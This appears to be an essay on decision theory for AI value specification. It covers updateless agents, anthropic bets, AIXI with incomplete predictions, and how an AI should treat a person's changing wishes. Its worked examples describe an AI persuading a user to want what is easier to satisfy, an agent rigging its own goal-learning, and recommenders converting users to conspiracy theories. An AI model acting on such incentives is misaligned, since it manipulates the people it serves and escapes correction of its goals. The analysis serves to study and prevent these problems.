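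In Nesov's original puzzle, the person who loses 100 dollars could have won 10,000 instead, so a policy of paying is a good gamble for that person. With two populations, nobody in the tails population could have received the 10 units, so they cannot regard their loss as a lost bet that they might have won. The updateless policy is much easier to defend if the same people exist whichever way the coin lands, because each of them then has a reason to want it beforehand.

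A symmetrical variant of the puzzle seems to favour giving up the unit even when the coin toss determines which of two populations exists. Whichever population exists, the predictor asks the AI to give up 1 of that population's units, and gives the population 10 if the AI would also have agreed had the coin landed the other way. An updateless AI agrees in both cases, so the people who exist always gain a net 9 units. An AI that counts only what its act causes after the toss refuses in both cases, and they gain nothing. But an AI that cares only about actual people can also get them the 9 units if it treats its own choice as evidence of what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. The variant supports taking this link between choices into account, but it does not show that people who don't exist should count.

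The AI can have a utility function without having observed the coin, because U* covers both outcomes. But someone has to decide how much weight, if any, the heads population should get once the AI has seen tails. If that population's share of the total weight is h, the AI pays when 10h > 1 − h, which means when h is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

Requiring an agent's values to be stable does not determine this weight. Dai points out that an updateless agent may value different copies of itself differently, as long as the weights do not change with what it observes. The same applies to populations. An AI whose utility function gave the heads population no weight from the start would refuse both before and after the toss, and would never want to bind itself. It would also have no reason to help the heads population if the coin landed heads.

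### Writing selfishness as a fixed function

One compromise is a fixed utility function that means "value whoever exists", but several functions fit that description and recommend different policies. The same problem arises for an individual who wants to be selfish while keeping stable values. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, looks for the right decision in puzzles about one's own location without first assigning probabilities to the locations, and finds that it depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

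Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each person, without knowing how the coin landed, can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays 1 dollar on tails. They all reason alike, so either everyone buys or nobody does. If they care about the total amount of money people have, buying is worth

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

and they should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. If they care about the average amount per person, the two tickets on tails count as much as the single ticket on heads. Buying is then worth 0.5 − x, and they should pay no more than 1/2.

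Armstrong and a critic disagreed in 2014 about how much selfish people should pay for a bet that returns 1 if a coin lands tails. The critic imagined two rooms, each with a gnome who exists however the coin lands. Each gnome wants as much money as possible in its own room. On heads, a person appears in one of the rooms at random, and on tails, a person appears in each. If the bet costs x, a gnome has a 1/4 probability of seeing someone lose x, 1/4 of seeing nobody, and 1/2 of seeing someone gain 1 − x. The expected gain is 0.5 − 0.75x, so the gnome would advise paying up to 2/3, the same limit as for people who care about the total.

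Armstrong had modelled selfishness as an even mixture of caring about the other person and hating them. For someone who hates the other person, the two people's gains on tails cancel out, leaving only the possible loss on heads, so buying at price x is worth −0.5x. Buying is worth 1 − 1.5x to someone who cares about the other person, so the even mixture is worth 0.5 − x, and selfish people should pay at most 1/2. Armstrong granted that the gnomes seemed to support his critic, but doubted that adding them left the problem unchanged. A gnome who was certain to see a person on heads would also pay at most 1/2.

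The arithmetic is simple on both sides, but the two sides disagree about what selfishness implies for a world in which you might not exist. Ordinary selfishness may never have required an answer to that. Telling an AI to "value whoever exists" leaves a similar gap. Its designers have to specify whether twice as many people should count for twice as much, and they cannot learn this by observing which population exists.

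### Does an updateless agent need expected utility?

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, goes further and thinks the concept of maximising expected utility is a mistake. Every argument he knows for it assumes that agents stop caring about a possible world once an observation rules it out. In his view, agents that would not want to change themselves are updateless, meaning that they keep caring about worlds that their observations rule out.

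The independence axiom allows the AI to give up the unit in the mugging, though this can look like a direct violation. After tails, the AI would rather keep the unit, yet it prefers the whole gamble in which it gives up the unit on tails to the one in which it keeps it. The axiom applies only to gambles that differ in one respect, and these two also differ on heads, where the AI gets 10 in the first and 0 in the second. An AI that calculates 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, but chooses policies instead of acts.

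Garrabrant objects to the usual defence of the axiom, which is that what would have happened on heads is irrelevant once the coin has landed tails. An updateless agent already rejects this reasoning in the mugging, so it needs another reason to accept the axiom. Without one, it could rank whole gambles in any consistent way and choose the policy that leads to the gamble it ranks highest.

For example, an AI might rank policies by how the worse-off of the two possible populations would fare. Paying leaves the tails population at −1, while refusing leaves both at 0, so this AI refuses. It would have refused before the toss too, so it has no reason to commit itself in advance. Its ranking violates independence because it ignores improvements to the better result in a gamble. An agent can therefore be updateless without paying, since averaging over worlds is a separate assumption. The general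 form of preferences in *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows such a ranking.

Nesov replies that updatelessness also has a gap, because an updateless agent chooses a policy once, in one situation, and has no other decision for that choice to be consistent with. He thinks that a good decision theory needs some principle of coherence, and that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness is. On this view, the AI with two possible populations can still use expected utility to combine their interests. The prior and U* are enough to apply it, but updatelessness alone does not require it.

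### Before which observation?

The case for paying depends heavily on the claim that agents would bind themselves if they could. A puzzle Dai listed in 2023 weakens this claim. Suppose three agents know that two of them are updateless and one follows causal decision theory, but not which is which. Two of the three are picked at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

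An updateless agent that plays meets the other updateless agent half the time. If both always cooperate, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, more than the 1 they would get by always defecting. So they cooperate, and the causal agent defects and gets 5. It would get only 3 if it became updateless, so it has no reason to change. Dai concludes that causal agents do not always want to become more like updateless ones, which removes a major argument for updateless decision theory. The argument still applies to the mugging, where every agent that updates would have gained by committing itself in advance.

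In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study more formally when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work required an agent to prove that its later actions would meet some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Armstrong had noted that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results can help show that an AI will keep its utility function, but its designers must still choose that function.

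Critics object to what such agents do once they know the facts. Much of this criticism concerns functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory. *Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, calls functional decision theory too underspecified to give real recommendations, and finds those it supposedly gives extremely implausible. Vagueness is little problem in the case of the two populations, because the example stipulates exactly how the AI's policy affects each one. The objection that the recommendation is implausible is stronger, since the AI knows that nobody will benefit from the unit it gives up. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reports that Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called such a recommendation "insane", while the theory's defenders insist that it makes sense.

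The essay suggests reading these theories as being about commitment, so that both sides can be right about the coin. Committing to pay is the better policy before the toss, even though refusing is the better act after tails. This may end some of the argument among philosophers, but designers still have to build an AI that either pays or refuses.

The relevant coin may have landed long before the designers started work, so the fact that they choose the AI's policy in advance may not favour paying. If they belong to the tails population and already know it, their own prior gives heads no weight. An AI that starts from that prior can be fully updateless and still refuse, because paying was never worth more than −1 to it. It would pay only if the designers deliberately gave it a prior from before they learned that they exist. They would then be asking it to give up something of theirs for a bet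 they already knew they had lost.

A logically omniscient AI is never uncertain about a coin flip decided by a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi as its coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. A person who cannot calculate the digit may give each result a probability of 0.5 and wish to commit to paying. The AI knows the digit from the start. If the digit is odd, no prior the AI could hold makes the arrangement worth 4.5, so the AI refuses without having observed anything.

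## Preferences that depend on facts still in the future

Unlike the coin and the digit of pi, which have fixed values, Ana's wishes can change after the AI has built something for her. Some of the facts that matter may therefore not exist yet when the AI has to act.

The future matters to Ana's AI in three ways. First, part of the world it values is still in the future, such as the years in which a garden grows. Second, evidence about what Ana wants today may arrive only tomorrow, when she answers a question. Third, Ana may form new wishes, and so may people who have not yet been born.

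Only new wishes pose a problem for defining the AI's utility function. The function is defined over complete worlds, which include their futures, and evidence that arrives late is about a fact that is already settled. But if Ana wants a workshop in March and a garden in May, "what Ana wants" has no single value in that world. "What the resident of this house wants" had the same problem in a world with two copies of the AI.

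### Histories that stop early

Dewey's value learner and many other formal agents value the future by scoring whole interaction histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI in this way, replacing its sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the score only slightly. Without it there may be no best plan, as with the button that was always worth slightly more if the agent waited another day.

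One difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. The program behind a hypothesis may print ten predictions and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can pick out all the programs that do this, so AIXI has to keep them. Suppose a hypothesis gives the history so far a probability of 0.5, and only two observations can come next. It gives 0.3 to the history followed by the first observation and 0.1 to the history followed by the second. These add up to 0.4, so 0.1 of the probability is missing.

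Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state in which the reward is always 0. An agent whose rewards are all negative therefore has a reason to seek death. They also show that, under certain conditions, AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it is safe, whatever the true risk. This makes some sense, because an agent only observes histories in which it has survived.

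Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The hypothesis does not specify what comes next, so the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation, which gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. As in Kosoy and Appel's theory, a plan's score is its lowest expected utility over the set. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this score with the Choquet integral.

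The two interpretations can favour opposite plans. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at every step and receives that number as its reward. Each time it chooses 2, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value, so always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing 2 is worth

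Σ_t 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) × 2 = 2/3

where one factor of 2^(−t) is the discount and the other is the probability of still being there at step t. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because the example contains no lower reward. Always choosing 2 is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, which makes it the better of the two plans.

Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

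A logically omniscient agent would know which programs stop making predictions and could drop them. If it kept them, it would have to decide how to interpret the missing predictions. For Ana's AI, a score of 0 after its own death would be wrong, because a garden can go on pleasing her after the AI has stopped working. Its designers could instead score a history that ends early as they would any other, by averaging over the worlds in which it might occur. Whichever interpretation they choose, every plan gets a number, so the AI can have a utility function even if its predictions are incomplete.

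### The envelope

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an envelope to show when it matters that an AI learns its goal late. Suppose the AI is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote on a sheet in the envelope an hour ago. Even if the AI doesn't open the envelope until tomorrow, nothing it does will change what is inside. Until then it can average over the possible reward functions, and it has an ordinary reason to look, since knowing the right one would help it choose its actions.

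Now suppose the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. The AI is still uncertain about the contents, but it can now decide them by writing an easy goal on the sheet.

### Persuading Ana

Ana's later wishes are like the second envelope. Suppose asking her doesn't lower the score, and a workshop scores only 0.5 even if she wants one, perhaps because the plot is too small for a good one. A garden still scores 1 if she wants it, and anything she doesn't want scores 0. The AI can also persuade her to want a garden, but doing so lowers the score by 0.05.

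| Plan | Score by her wishes at the start | Score by her later wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then build what she names | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Persuade her to want a garden, then build it | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Ask, persuade her only if she wants a workshop, then build a garden | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Asking honestly scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the AI persuades her, she is certain to want the garden she gets, so the plan scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 by her later wishes. The garden has only a 0.6 probability of matching her wishes at the start, so by those wishes the plan scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. Persuasion therefore scores higher than honest asking only if plans are judged by her later wishes.

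Persuading Ana to want a garden scores higher than honestly asking what she wants, because she is easier to satisfy if she wants a garden. If a workshop could satisfy her fully, honest asking would score 1 and no plan could score higher. Range normalisation would also remove the incentive to persuade her, but only because the scores would no longer reflect that a small workshop leaves her less satisfied.

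A complete world includes Ana's wishes at every date, so the AI could write down the function behind either column in advance. But the facts about her do not determine which function it should use.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by treating a person's reward function as part of the state that an AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans over three or more steps.

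Shortening the AI's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it would not remove every incentive to influence people. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click still has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the click but reduces the user's trust later.

### When a learner has no reason to steer

Armstrong's "indifferent" agent receives compensation for changes in its values, but he also looked for a condition under which a learner would not need compensation. He imagines an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct, one that gives a point per cake and one that gives a point per death. It can ask which is correct, and it already expects the answer to be cakes. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it does not ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5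 × 3 = 1.5. It avoids asking because that gives it the higher score.

The agent can predict the answer, but the prediction has not changed its credences. Ordinary beliefs do not work this way. Before someone makes an observation, the average of the credences they might have afterwards must equal the credence they have now. Armstrong asks for the same in learning values. For every utility function u and every act a,

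E[P(u is right) after a] = P(u is right) now

Asking Ana honestly meets this condition. Her AI's current credence in the garden function is 0.6, and it expects her answer to move that credence to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.6. Persuading her violates the condition if the AI treats her later wish as the right one, because its credence is then certain to rise from 0.6 to 1.

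An example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that the condition is still too weak. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The probability that it ends up wanting white to win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the condition holds. But the agent will swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

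Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact h:

E[P(u is right | h) after a] = P(u is right | h) now

If h is "the coin lands on white", swapping changes the probability that white's victory is the right goal from 1 to 0, so this version rules out swapping. An agent that meets the full condition, and judges its future acts by its future utility function, gains nothing by steering what it learns. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful.

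The 2020 paper defines a learning process as "uninfluenceable" if a fixed rule gives each possible environment a goal, or probabilities for several goals, and the agent learns its goal only by finding out which environment it is in. The agent cannot manipulate such a process. U* has this structure if Ana's wish is outside the AI's control.

For example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns something that was true all along. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 whichever career was right, since the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

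Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning goals "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change which goal it expects to learn. They prove that any such process, perhaps after its goals are relabelled, can lead the agent to choose a plan that is certain to be worse than another available plan by every goal it might learn.

They also simulated the child on a small grid, with money on one square and a stethoscope on another. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent with a riggable process never asked them and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own undecided values but −0.1 by the right goal. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

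Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to avoid manipulation therefore have to give up flexibility and settle a great deal beforehand, including, in Ana's case, which of her wishes the AI should serve.

### Her wishes at a fixed date

The simplest anchor is what Ana wanted on the day the AI was switched on. The AI cannot change what she wanted then, so it asks honestly and scores 0.8. But if she later changes her mind, the AI still serves her earlier wish.

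Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how badly serving a person's initial wishes can go. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although he now rates every further step at −10. The AI ignores his later wishes, but it can still change them. If Bob happens to be a conspiracy theorist on the date chosen for fixing his wishes, an AI that serves those wishes will try to keep him one.

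Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a milder form of the problem, in which each person's AI keeps updating its picture of that person's values but lags behind. The AI also draws the person towards its picture. Meanwhile, the person tries to adapt to surroundings in which the most useful values drift at a speed v. For a single person, the distance between their values and the most useful ones settles at

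v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the AI's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the model's standard settings, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the distance is 40v, twice what it would be without the AI's pull. If the AI updates ten times more slowly, the distance is 220v. As λ approaches zero, the case of an AI that sticks to a fixed date, the distance grows without limit.

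After a large, sudden shock in the simulations, people whose AI pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose AI pulled strongly stayed badly adapted. The second group kept using their AI because, in the model, people trust an AI that agrees with them.

These results describe a model, not real people. Tomašev and colleagues assume that every environment has a best set of values and that an AI always draws people back towards its picture of them. Those assumptions make it unsurprising that a stronger pull does harm. The formula is more informative about how much the harm depends on the speed of updating.

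A fixed date also leaves out people who are not yet born. Ana's grandchildren may use the plot for longer than she does, but they have no wishes on the day the AI starts. They count only as far as Ana and others alive at the time care about them. This matters more for an AI that serves a whole society. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites survey research by Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early experiences shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones.

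Designers could give each person a separate date, such as their eighteenth birthday. That would include the grandchildren, but the AI would have eighteen years to shape what each of them wanted on that date. The AI might also affect which children were born.

### Her wishes without the AI

The AI's goal can also be defined by what Ana would have wanted if nobody had switched the AI on. Armstrong and colleagues apply this idea to the envelope by instructing the AI to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if the AI had stayed off. The AI can still put its own message inside, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. They show that the same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

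This anchor allows for ordinary changes of mind. Suppose that, without the AI, Ana would still want a garden in spring if she wants one today, and would switch to wanting one with probability 0.5 if she wants a workshop today. The probability that she would want a garden in spring is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Building a garden scores 0.8, and persuading her first would lower the score to 0.75.

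But asking Ana today and building what she names would now score only 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The AI will therefore build a garden even if she tells it that she wants a workshop. The AI may be right about what would have happened without it, but its arrival may have changed Ana's life so that she goes on wanting a workshop. She would then have a garden that she would have wanted only if the AI had not arrived.

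The designers must also specify what "without the AI" means. It could mean that this one machine stays off while Ana's neighbours keep using theirs, or that nobody ever developed AI. A logically omniscient AI with a good enough model of Ana and her surroundings could work out what follows from each description, but the designers would have to choose between them. Nobody could check the answer directly by observing the actual Ana. Carroll and colleagues use a similar baseline, in which the AI does nothing, and accept that it is hard to define in practice.

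They also point out that the baseline rules out some good influence. People may use an AI tutor or therapist partly because they hope it will change what they want. An AI that serves only the wishes they would have had without it has no reason to help them become wiser than they would have been. It may still push someone like Derek into a life he will hate, if his ambition to be a poet would have lasted without the AI.

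Using this anchor for future generations creates a further problem. If the AI changes who meets whom, many of the people who are eventually born would not have existed without it, so they have no wishes in the imagined world. The AI would be serving them according to the wishes of people who would have been born in that world but will never exist.

### An average over present and future selves

People face a version of this problem too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. Conservation would suit her present values because it leaves some room for self-direction. But police training would probably teach her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. According to Tomašev and colleagues' summary, Pettigrew thinks a person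 like Aneri should choose by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves.

Suppose Ana's AI gives weight v to her later wishes and 1 − v to her wishes at the start. Honest asking scores 0.8 for every v. Asking her and then persuading her if she wants a workshop scores

0.58 × (1 − v) + 0.98 × v = 0.58 + 0.4v

This is more than 0.8 if v is above 0.55. With equal weights it is 0.78, so the AI remains honest by a small margin. If a workshop satisfied Ana 0.3 instead of 0.5, honest asking would score 0.72, so the AI would persuade her. Averaging reduces the incentive to manipulate but doesn't remove it, because the AI still gains by changing the later self.

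The average also needs weights and a common scale for the different selves. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether utilities can be compared between selves, and the second half of the book to the weights. In one of his cases, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. Friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place, both at once. She may have to join the band if her past selves count in proportion to how long they lasted. But if they count for nothing, it is less obvious why her future selves should count, since she doesn't have their values now either.

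Another problem is that an AI that gives most weight to what Ana wants now will rank plans differently later, when "now" refers to a different time. Like the egoist about to be copied, it therefore has a reason to commit in advance to the plan it prefers today. Tying the weights to calendar dates would keep its utility function stable, but the designers would again have to choose a special date.

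In principle, the average could include people who are not yet born. The average would then depend on how much weight additional people add, a question for population ethics. The AI could also raise its score by helping to bring about a population that is easy to satisfy. This is the same incentive as the one to persuade Ana to want a garden, except that nobody has to change their mind.

### Judging how a wish changed

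None of these anchors directly accounts for how Ana came to change her mind. She might give up the workshop because she learned that the plot floods every winter, or because the AI flattered her until she agreed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with human feedback that shifts over time, argues that an AI should ideally follow legitimate changes in preference, such as those that reflect a person's well-formed preferences, and may need to ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, and the paper finds that the causes seem to vary widely between people.

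Carroll and colleagues try to avoid that judgement by requiring unanimity. Their rule allows a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Say an empty plot scores 0. If Ana wants a workshop, she rates being persuaded and given a garden at −0.05, so the rule forbids that plan. But if an unwanted building is slightly worse than an empty plot, the rule also forbids building a garden when Ana asks for one, as long as she could come to want a workshop instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

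Kanwal and Tran object that the unanimity rule would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and would have designers limit it. One limit would be on how much conflict an AI may cause between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, and another on how strongly the person would reject what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with.

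If the AI talked Ana into having a garden, she would pass the second test, because by then she would be glad to have it. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which might cover this case. To apply them, the AI would need a standard that distinguishes telling Ana about the floods from flattering her, but her wishes about that standard may also differ before and after the change.
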